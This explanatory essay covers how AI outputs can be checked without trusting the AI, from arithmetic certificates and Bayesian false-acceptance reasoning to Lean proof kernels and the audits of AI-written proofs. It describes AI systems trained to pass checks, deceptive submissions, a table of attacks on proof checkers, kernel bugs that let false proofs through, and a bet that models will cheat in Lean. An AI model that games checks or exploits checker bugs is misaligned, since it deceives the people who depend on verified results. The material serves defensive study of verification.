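# How AI outputs can be checked, from formal proof to forecasts that resolve years later

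## What does it mean to check an AI's output without trusting the AI?

AI systems now produce mathematical proofs, computer programs, scientific findings, forecasts and reviews of other people's work. A user can accept such an output because the AI has usually been right about similar things and is probably right again, or they can check it. A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output, from a multiplication that takes seconds to a clinical trial that takes years. Checks also differ in how much the user must still trust the AI, which is harder to see than how much they cost or how long they take.

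The simplest case is arithmetic. Suppose an AI outputs the line 8051 = 83 × 97. Anyone can multiply the two numbers, and if the product is 8051, the line is true, whether it came from a careful AI, a broken one or a random guess. The two factors are a certificate for the claim that 8051 is not prime. A certificate is extra data, supplied with an answer, that lets anyone confirm the answer quickly. Now suppose the AI outputs only "8051 has no factor between 2 and 79". No single multiplication confirms that. The obvious check is to divide 8051 by all 22 primes below 80 and see that each leaves a remainder. This takes a few minutes for a four-digit number, but no computer could finish it for a number of several hundred digits with a correspondingly large bound.

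### A certificate from July 2026

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller raised in 1939, is about polynomial maps: rules that turn n complex numbers into n others, each output being a polynomial in the inputs. The Jacobian determinant of such a map is an expression built from its partial derivatives, and near any point where it is nonzero the map has an inverse. Keller's question was whether a map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere must have a single polynomial inverse that works everywhere. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three dimensions that has no such inverse. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, writes out its three components:

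f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Checking it takes two steps. The first is to compute the nine partial derivatives and expand the determinant, which simplifies to −2. The second is to evaluate the map at the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). At the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and f₁ is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two components are 0. The other two points also map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse because it sends three different points to the same place.

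Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls this "an extremely quick verification". But he concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find the map, because 1,299 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish and a generic polynomial of degree seven has only 120 free coefficients.

Other people could repeat the check immediately with tools of their own choosing. A mathematician's blog post, *Jacobian conjecture solution*, gives a few lines of Mathematica that do it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, did it in Isabelle, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof). AI helped write the Isabelle proof, which is harmless for the same reason that Claude's part in finding the map is harmless. In the same week, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does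 not imply everywhere*, reported asking Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample was found. Claude replied that there was no counterexample and that the problem was still open. Its mistake didn't affect the check, because the map still sends the three points to the same image.

Even here, the reader must trust two things, neither of which includes the AI. The first is the specification, the exact statement of what an output is supposed to achieve or prove. Alpöge's map refutes the conjecture in three dimensions, and in every higher dimension if one leaves the extra coordinates unchanged, but the two-dimensional case is still open. A reader who thought the conjecture had been refuted in every dimension would have misread the specification. The second is the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for an accepted output to meet the specification.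 This could be the reader's own algebra, Mathematica, or Isabelle and the computer it runs on.

### Certificates before AI

Decades ago, computer scientists worked out the theory of checking an output without trusting the program that produced it, with ordinary buggy software in mind. In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed program checkers, which test a program's answer on the input at hand without establishing whether the program is right in general. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues later surveyed what they called certifying algorithms, which return a certificate with every answer so that the user can check it. In a standard example, a program reports that 97 is the largest number dividing both 8051 and 8633, and gives the equation 14 × 8633 − 15 × 8051 = 97 as the certificate. Without looking at the program, the user can confirm that 97 divides both numbers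 and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of the two numbers must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 97, so no common divisor can be larger than 97.

That example certifies that something does not exist, which is usually harder than certifying that something does. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that finding a solution proves there is one, whereas someone who has found none may not have looked hard enough. Sometimes a certificate is still available. Some optimisation problems come with data showing that no better solution exists, or no solution at all, and a phone can check what took a large computer to find. The claim that 8051 has no divisor below 80 except 1 also has a certificate, the factorisation 83 × 97. Both factors are prime (dividing each by 2, 3, 5 and 7 is enough to show it), and a number has only one prime factorisation,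 so no smaller divisor except 1 is possible.

Most of what people want from an AI has no certificate in this sense. Even in mathematics, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), a benchmark of 68 open problems, notes that the vast majority of open problems call for a proof of a general statement, with no object to exhibit and test. A proof in a formal language is checked by a kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that alone decides whether a proof is valid. A program is usually checked by tests, which sample its behaviour. A claim about nature needs an experiment, and a forecast has to wait for later events. Everything else is judged by people or by a model judge, an AI model that grades another model's output.

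The phrase "easy to verify" conflates four properties of a check: cost, delay, error rate and independence from the AI. A check is more independent the less one's confidence in an accepted output depends on one's opinion of the AI that produced it. Waiting for an election result to check a forecast costs nothing but takes months. A model judge responds in seconds and costs very little, but if it has the same blind spots as the model it grades, its approval adds little assurance beyond that model's own claim to be correct. Error rate and independence are more closely related but still distinct, since a test suite that catches nearly every honest mistake can still leave its user relying on the AI not to have written code that fools the tests.

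### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the amount by which a pass should raise somebody's confidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance that a right output passes ÷ chance that a wrong output passes)

The prior odds are the odds that the output is right before anyone has checked it, and they reflect the user's opinion of the AI. The false acceptance rate is the chance that a wrong output passes the check.

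If a check passes 95% of right outputs and has a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, a right output is 950 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. A user who thinks the AI is right half the time starts at odds of 1 to 1 and, after the output passes, ends at 950 to 1, or 99.9%. A sceptic who gives the AI a 5% chance of being right starts at 1 to 19 and ends at 50 to 1, or 98%. If the false acceptance rate rises to 20%, the ratio drops from 950 to 4.75.

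| Confidence before the check | After a pass, at 0.1% false acceptance | After a pass, at 20% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 83% |
| 5% | 98% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 83% | 2% |

The first two users began 45 percentage points apart. The strong check brings them within two points of each other. The weak check widens the gap to 63 points, and each user's belief still depends mostly on what they already thought of the AI. The bottom row shows that even a strong check can leave doubt when right answers are very rare, as with claimed solutions to a famous problem from a system with a poor record. In that case, a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand still leaves about one chance in six that the accepted output is wrong.

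How often right outputs pass matters much less for trust. If the strong check rejected half of all right outputs, the sceptic would still end at 96%, but the user would lose good work. For example, Adamczewski and Bloom report that the makers of an earlier benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, withdrew two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

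The prior drops out of the formula when the false acceptance rate is zero, unless the prior is also zero. Multiplying 83 by 97 is such a check, as long as the multiplication is done correctly. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, similarly argues that if there were a perfect test of an academic paper's quality, nobody would need to rely on the author's reputation. Cunningham expects language models to make reputation matter less for questions settled by human judgment, which is easy to consult, and more for questions settled by facts about the world that are hard to obtain.

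### The same check, different producers

A check's false acceptance rate depends on where the wrong outputs come from, so it isn't a fixed property of the check.

How often a check accepts wrong answers depends on how those answers were produced. A user in a hurry might check the factorisation 8051 = 83 × 97 by its last digits only, confirming that 3 × 7 ends in 1, as 8051 does. If the AI makes innocent errors that are spread evenly over the ten possible last digits, this check accepts about one wrong answer in ten. That rate rises if a developer trains the AI by rewarding every answer that passes, because the training reinforces any habit that gets the last digit right, even if the other digits are wrong. Generating many answers and keeping those that pass has the same effect without any training. An AI that intends to deceive and knows about the check will make every wrong answer pass,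 which raises the false acceptance rate to 100%.

Alfred Kempe made an innocent error in the proof of the four-colour theorem he published in 1879, and eleven years passed before another mathematician found it. A check that has been tested only on innocent errors may be of very little use against an AI trained to pass it. HorizonMath, another benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, accepts a proposed formula for a number if the formula's value agrees with the number to high precision. An AI could meet that standard by typing in the digits, so HorizonMath adds a model judge to reject such entries. The soundness of a numerical test then rests partly on an AI's judgment. For their own benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom use a proof checker whose developers assumed that the submitter is actively trying to cheat.

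A user's opinion of the AI can affect their confidence in a checked output in two ways. The prior odds that the output is correct depend on how capable the user thinks the AI is, and the user's estimate of the check's false acceptance rate may depend on what they think the AI is trying to do. A check removes the need to trust the AI only if wrong outputs rarely pass, regardless of what kind of producer made them.

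Repeated attempts raise the risk even when every error is innocent. If each wrong output has a chance f of passing, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n wrong outputs passes is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Over 30 wrong tries, the chance of at least one false acceptance is about 3% when f is 0.1%, and 99.9% when f is 20%. With the weak check, an AI that cannot solve a problem will almost certainly have a wrong solution accepted by the thirtieth try. With the strong check, the chance reaches one half after about 700 wrong tries, which a machine can easily make.

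A user who hears only of the success should therefore discount it. Suppose an AI either has a working method for a problem, so that all its tries are right, or has none, so that all are wrong, and suppose the user learns only that at least one of 30 tries passed. Under the strong check the ratio falls from 950 to about 34, and the sceptic who started at 5% ends at 64% instead of 98%. Under the weak check the ratio is almost exactly 1, so the news of a pass is worth nothing. (Real tries are rarely independent. If they all repeat one mistake, the extra tries add less risk than the formula gives, and if the AI learns from each rejection they add more.)

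Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Not knowing the total number of attempts is a serious gap in the evidence about what AI systems can do. It doesn't affect whether the Jacobian counterexample is correct, because the determinant is −2 however many failed maps Claude may have produced beforehand.

### Which tasks have a good check

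The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a reward strengthens whatever led to the good ones, so the training needs only a procedure that can score attempts. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable: people agree on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many can be checked at once, the verdict closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses guessing and checking to improve solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. Andrej Karpathy uses a similar argument to explain why AI ability is so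 uneven, far ahead in mathematics and code but behind in work that depends on context and common sense.

Wei also makes the stronger prediction that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. This is hard to test because it concerns the long run, but a good check doesn't make a problem easy. *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five models on problems that each have about as definitive a check as exists. With $300 to spend on each problem, the best model solved 3% and the others solved none. AI can also make progress on tasks that are hard to check. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 models from three years of development one such task, reproducing a piece of research, and found steady partial improvement that a pass-or-fail verdict would have hidden.

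Wei's argument raises a problem for trust, however. The tasks that are easy to check automatically are the ones on which developers can train AI systems against checks. Users are therefore best equipped to catch innocent errors on the same tasks where the AI is most likely to have been trained to pass checks.

Some outputs are harder to check than to produce. Wei's example is a new diet, which takes a sentence to propose and years to evaluate. John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, goes further, attributing the common belief that checking is easy to a biased sample. People who hold it tend to think of what computer scientists call NP problems, which are roughly those whose solutions are easy to verify. Verifying is easier than solving for problems that are easy to verify, but Wentworth is right that this tells us little. His counterexample is that anyone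 can write a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

In the replies to the post, one commenter objects that a user who asks for a program that halts, and gets an incomprehensible one, can say "try again". Wentworth answers that this works for awkward borderline cases but much less well against an adversary, who is looking for outputs that seem fine and aren't. The commenter then points out that it may be very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but it is usually easy to confirm a hole once somebody has pointed it out, and other AI systems can point out holes. That seems correct, and it is the same point as the one about factors, because a flaw has a certificate. As a third participant notes, there is usually no certificate for the absence of flaws, so a user can keep finding and fixing them without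 ever being able to conclude that none are left.

In a later exchange under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth gives examples where the problem arises before any computation. In one, somebody wants the refrigerator that is best by their own long-term values but cannot write down what that means. Even a flawless-looking proof that a certain model is the best would be useless to them, because they could not tell whether it made the right assumptions about their values. In another, a hundred workers each make one part of a product, the product fails, and no one can say afterwards whether a given worker did the job properly. There might be a specification for that worker's part, but the information needed to apply it is gone.

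Outputs can be hard to check for different reasons, and not all of them have a remedy. Money helps when a check is expensive, and patience helps when it is slow. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) excludes tasks judged by taste, such as writing a poem, from the verification problem because they have no objective answer to verify. Other checks are dangerous to run. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is the most informative test but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may mislead. The note raises this concern about research on keeping very capable AI systems under control, where the direct test would be to deploy one and see what happens. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*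 (2026) adds that such research may come to depend on arguments no human can follow, in which case human reviewers could not spot the errors.

Several commenters give a good answer to Wentworth's halting example for cases where the user can write down the specification. The user can require the AI to supply a proof that its program halts, and reject any program whose proof is missing or too hard to check. This will reject some good programs too, but the user does not have to decide whether an arbitrary program halts. If the proof is written in a suitable formal language, a short, simple program can check whether it is valid.

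## What must still be trusted when a computer accepts an AI's proof?

Multiplying 83 by 97 settles a claim about one number. Proof assistants extend that kind of check to general theorems, but they require every step of the argument to be written in a formal language. Most mathematicians who do this use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Thomas Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

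Until recently people wrote formal proofs by hand, which was slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Nobody is going to read all of it, so anyone who believes the theorem because of that code is relying on the checker.

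### From source code to kernel

Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line names the theorem and states that 2 equals 2. `by` tells Lean to expect a tactic, which is a small program that builds a proof. `rfl` is the tactic for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* introduces the same theorem with `sorry` in place of `rfl`. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of any proof so that people can leave gaps while they work, but it gives a warning.

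Lean first elaborates the source, filling in what the author left implicit. It infers that 2 is a natural number here, picks the matching definition of equality and runs the tactic. This produces a proof term, a fully explicit expression in Lean's core language. The term for this theorem is just the reflexivity rule applied to the number 2, but a serious theorem's term can run to gigabytes.

The kernel then checks the term. Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof of the statement as a value of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When the term applies such a function to an argument, the kernel confirms that the argument is a proof of A before it concludes B. It checks the whole term this way, then compares the resulting type with the stated theorem. If a buggy tactic offered the reflexivity term as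 a proof of 2 = 3, the kernel would compute that the term proves 2 = 2 and reject it. A bug in a tactic can therefore waste a user's time but, according to Lean's manual, it doesn't threaten soundness. The same applies to mistakes by an AI that writes Lean code, because the kernel checks its proofs too.

Axioms are statements that the kernel accepts without proof, and Lean has three standard ones. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets a mathematician treat related objects as one object, the way 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem, including those used by the theorems it depends on. A leftover `sorry` appears in the list as the axiom `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement.

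The idea of separating the search for a proof from the checking of it is old. Nicolaas de Bruijn, whose Automath system dates from the late 1960s, wanted the computer to write out each proof in full so that a small program could check it, one simple enough for sceptics to write their own version. Logicians now call this the de Bruijn criterion. In the 1970s, Robin Milner's LCF system provided similar protection in a different way. Paulson (2026) explains in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Milner designed a programming language, ML, in which "theorem" could be an abstract type, a kind of value that only the kernel's functions can create. Each of those functions carries out one rule of inference. Even faulty code outside the kernel has to call them to get a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store the proof afterwards.

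Isabelle and HOL Light follow Milner's LCF design, while Lean keeps its proof terms. The difference matters when a proof comes from a stranger or an AI. A Lean user can export the finished term to an inert file that any checker can read. In an LCF system, the user normally has to run the proof script and rely on the programming language to stop it from forging a theorem.

### What a dishonest submission could tamper with

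Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group.

A Lean file is a program, and compiling it can run arbitrary code on the user's machine. The file can also change what symbols mean. In *A better Lean checker* (2025), Jason Rute gave an example that redefines addition as multiplication, after which Lean accepts the "theorem" 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel is correct to accept it, because the statement now means 1 × 0 = 0. But the statement on the screen misleads the reader, and none of the officially supported tools of the time caught the problem.

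The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, maintains a tool called Comparator for such cases. The user writes a challenge file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the submitter supplies a solution file. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and checks the exported result outside the sandbox. For their benchmark of open Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom put Comparator in a separate container from the AI. They list six classes of attack that this arrangement defeats.

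| What the submission might do | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Alter the AI's own copy of Lean, Mathlib or the statement | Only the submission's source text leaves the AI's container |
| Run harmful code during compilation | The sandbox limits where the code can write, and Comparator reaches its verdict outside |
| Prove a different theorem that looks similar | The submitted statement must be identical to the trusted copy |
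| Redefine something the statement depends on | Every definition behind the statement must be identical too |
| Assume the result as an axiom, or leave a `sorry` | Comparator permits only the three standard axioms |
| Slip a theorem past the kernel | Comparator replays the whole submission through the kernel from scratch |

Adamczewski and Bloom write that after all this, we must still trust the Lean kernel, Comparator itself and its sandbox. The AI isn't on the list because the checks are meant to remove the need to trust it. The manual also lists the assumptions that Lean's logic is sound and that whoever wrote the challenge file stated the theorem they meant. Comparator's documentation has included a caution that nobody had independently tested how well it withstands malicious input.

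### When the compiler joins the trusted base

Some proofs contain long calculations, such as checking a million cases. The kernel can do these by unfolding definitions, but slowly. Lean also offers native evaluation, which compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and accepts the result through an extra axiom. This is much faster, but it adds a great deal to the trusted base. The compiler must be correct, and every fast replacement for a library function must agree with that function's logical definition on every possible input.

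In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that Lean could be made to prove a contradiction because one function's compiled version didn't match its logical definition. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes the function, a low-level one that cuts a piece out of a string of text. On one extreme input, the logical definition gave an empty string and the compiled version gave the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the piece was empty, and native evaluation proved that it wasn't. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the firm could derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor displayed the blue check marks that mean a proof has gone through. The firm's researchers had found the mismatch while trying out a code review method with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part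 of the problem about three hours after the report, and the remaining disagreement between the two versions was gone after five days.

The kernel was not at fault, and `#print axioms` reveals the trick by listing a fourth axiom. Comparator would have rejected the proof because of that axiom. The trick could mislead only a user who relied on the check marks alone. Users can therefore avoid having to trust the compiler's handling of a proof's calculations by accepting only AI-written proofs that use no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

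### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Two months earlier, Lean's kernel itself had accepted a false proof. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lothar Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Nobody has found a proof or an exception. Kumar's disproof contained no `sorry`, and it was also accepted by a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

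On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof, and reported the bug. According to De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the developers pushed a fix one hour after the report, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day. Lean's release note (2026) for that version warned that the bug worked even against Comparator.

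The disproof relied on two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on certain arguments in the definitions of nested inductive types, which are data types that refer to themselves through another type, such as a tree in which every branch holds a list of trees. Nanoda did perform that check, but old versions failed to verify a name elsewhere, and the disproof was built so that old nanoda would accept the part Lean left unchecked. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's checker had a fix for it, about a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

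De Moura considers the bug a programming mistake that leaves Lean's underlying theory intact. He also thinks independent checking still works, since the attack needed separate bugs in two programs and an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped it. He rejects a proposal to restrict metaprogramming (writing programs that generate Lean code), even though it was the only way to reach the bug. Someone who wants to cheat can tamper with the compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad input however it arrives.

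Paulson, who helped build Isabelle, drew nearly the opposite lesson. In his view, stored proof terms are a needless burden, kept as a backup in case the proof assistant fails, and when Lean finally did fail, the backup failed too. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

Two days later, de Moura's postmortem supplied some evidence. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had helped the Lean developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The AI found several more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had used these mistakes to pass off a false theorem, so Paulson could still say that independent checkers have yet to catch one in ordinary use. But these results are about as good as one could hope for as evidence of what nanoda adds against a determined cheat.

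Paulson's other complaint is harder to answer. Lean's kernel does too much, and each extra feature is another place for a mistake. Set theory and simple type theory, the logic behind HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL, assume only a few principles. Their users construct recursive functions and inductive types from those principles by tedious work outside the kernel, where an error can't lead to a contradiction. The Collatz bug was in exactly the kind of machinery that those systems leave out of the kernel. To anybody whose main concern is soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, and mentions Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. (Isabelle, Paulson admits, has had soundness bugs too.)

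Paulson objects to complicated bookkeeping, so his objection largely stands even if the theory of nested types was fine and only the bookkeeping went wrong. The Lean developers seem to agree at least in part. They are working on simpler kernels, and Breitner has since written a tool that builds every kind of Lean inductive type from five basic ones.

### Would an AI do this without being asked?

All the kernel bugs described so far require metaprogramming to send something unusual straight to the kernel. An AI that is honestly trying to prove a theorem is very unlikely to trigger one by accident, so the kernel's false acceptance rate for innocent errors is close to zero. We don't yet know how often an AI will look for a bug instead of a proof.

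AI models can clearly find bugs in proof checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that there was a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. In July, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release note (2026) for the fix, Comparator was safe from this bug because the attack had to run in the same process as the kernel.

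*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet about soundness bugs in Lean, in which the loser donates to a charity the winner chooses. Max, who bets in the affirmative, expects AI models to cheat in Lean because theorem proving is the best available domain for reinforcement learning against an automatic check, a lot of money is going into that kind of training, and it reliably produces models that cheat. Max adds that models may already have cheated this way, since it isn't clear that everyone at OpenAI who reported a soundness bug to the Lean FRO had set out to find one.

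As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to, though some publicity stunts had made it look that way. Breitner and Max can both be right, because Breitner is describing what has come to light so far and Max is arguing about what this kind of training tends to produce.

### Kernels that come with a proof

The obvious remedy is to prove that the checker itself is correct. Mario Carneiro has been working for several years on such a proof for lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean. The summer's bugs made this work urgent, and in October the Lean FRO released a kernel with a finished proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces this kernel, con-leche. Claude wrote both the kernel and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions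 and theorems con-leche accepts can be read as true statements about sets. A proof of `False` has no such reading, so con-leche cannot accept one.

The first condition is that the set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The second condition is that the compiler correctly turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. If the Lean compiler has a bug, the Rust compiler is unlikely to have the same one.

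Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, even though bugs in that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. This apparent circularity would do harm only if the correctness proof itself exploited a bug in the official kernel. That is very unlikely to happen by accident, for the reason given above. To do it deliberately, Claude would have had to slip an exploit past the person supervising the work.

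### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from a known family at the negative even numbers. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, as the Jacobian counterexample had been. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. It came with no paper, only a four-page announcement, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

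Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the Xena blog, with four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean code. He was responding to a collection of 722 papers from OpenAI, many of which came with Lean code that nobody had yet checked against these questions. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered the questions for Alpöge's proof within a day, in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its signatories have "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

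Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the informal one. This was easy to check here, because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted.

The next question is whether the code compiles, which is not certain with millions of lines. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM. Alpöge's library has 175,187 modules. Andrew Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a page linked from the joint statement, that all of them compiled without an error on the day of release. The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 when compressed. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained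 the same export file.

The third question is whether the code proves the intended statement rather than a similar one. Community members wrote a separate file that states the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independently written tools, Comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, found that Alpöge's theorem exactly matches the statement in that file. Sutherland's audit also shows that the theorem depends only on the three standard axioms, which means the proof does not use native evaluation. This matters because Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the string bug that Trail of Bits had exploited, and the proof could not use that bug without native evaluation.

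Last, does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? Here the work of the previous four months paid off.

| Checker | Outcome on the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Official Lean kernel | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Accepted the full export in 27 min 42 s, on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted the full export in 3 min 15 s, on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted all modules, five of them only after a rerun with a higher step limit |
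| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36 | Declined, because the proof uses a kind of type they did not yet support |

Those are Sutherland's results as of the evening of 20 November, when the official kernel was still checking the export file. By the time of the joint statement, the kernel had finished and accepted the file, as had con-ron and several third-party checkers. Michael Rubinstein repeated the compilation, the axiom audit, the kernel replay and the nanoda check on computers at the University of Waterloo, without errors (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

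Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An agent that runs a check can also misreport it, so if these two reports were the only evidence, it would be fair to object that the AI was marking its own work. But Sutherland published the export file and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can run the checkers on the same file and see the result. Nanoda also does not rely on Claude's work on con-leche.

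The Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem confirmed a proof that number theorists had accepted since the 1990s. The Riemann proof has no such acceptance behind it, so for now confidence in it depends entirely on the checkers. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide, with help from three AI systems, that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims in classical language, none of which it proves outright. On 25 November, the GitHub user lsernau posted a much shorter Lean proof in *grh-lean*. Neither yet gives mathematicians a complete argument they can follow without a computer.

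An unrelated event on the same day is one example of the alternative. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added a note saying that several people, using AI models, had reported problems in the proof.

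### What agreement among kernels is worth

Suppose two kernels each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a given false proof. If they fail independently, the chance that both accept it is one in a million. But if the second has a one-in-ten chance of sharing the flaw whenever the first fails, the chance that both accept it is one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher. Programs written separately tend to share flaws. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 programs, each written by a different person from the same specification, on a million test cases, and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

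Some of Lean's kernels are more closely related than others. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug as well, because Carneiro had ported that part from the official kernel, so using both gave no more protection against that attack than using one. Con-ron uses con-leche's algorithm by design and guards only against faults in the compiler and its supporting software. Nanoda has a different author and is written in a different language. Its author also wrote *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book that explains the kernel to people who want to write their own checker. The book must have made it easier to write new checkers (Breitner counts 36), but a misunderstanding in a popular guide could end up in several of them.

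All of them implement the same logic, so their agreement can't show that the logic is consistent. On this point Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translates ordinary set theory into the calculus of inductive constructions, the family of type theories to which Lean belongs. Werner also translates one dialect of that calculus back into set theory with some additional infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals. A contradiction in that dialect would therefore produce a contradiction in this extended set theory, which logicians have studied for about a century without finding one. Werner's dialect is not exactly Lean's, but con-leche's correctness proof covers the difference by interpreting in set theory whatever con-leche accepts.

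Multiplying probabilities is the wrong model for an opponent who knows the checkers. Kumar's disproof passed two kernels by combining one bug in each, and a clever enough AI could do the same with three or four. The user's protection then depends on how many different bugs must be unfixed at the same time. For the Riemann proof, an attack would have needed working exploits against the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche, and con-leche's algorithm comes with a proof that no such exploit exists.

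The date a checker was written also matters, because the submitter of a proof can prepare only for kernels that already exist, and the export file cannot change afterwards without changing its hash. Somebody who doubts the Riemann proof in 2030 can write a new kernel and run it on the same 61.6 gigabytes, and no one in 2026 could have built the proof to get past it. The main obstacle to such rechecking is size. De Moura warns that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to the largest Lean projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines, and people in the Lean community are drafting proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines.

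## Does the formal statement say what its readers think it says?

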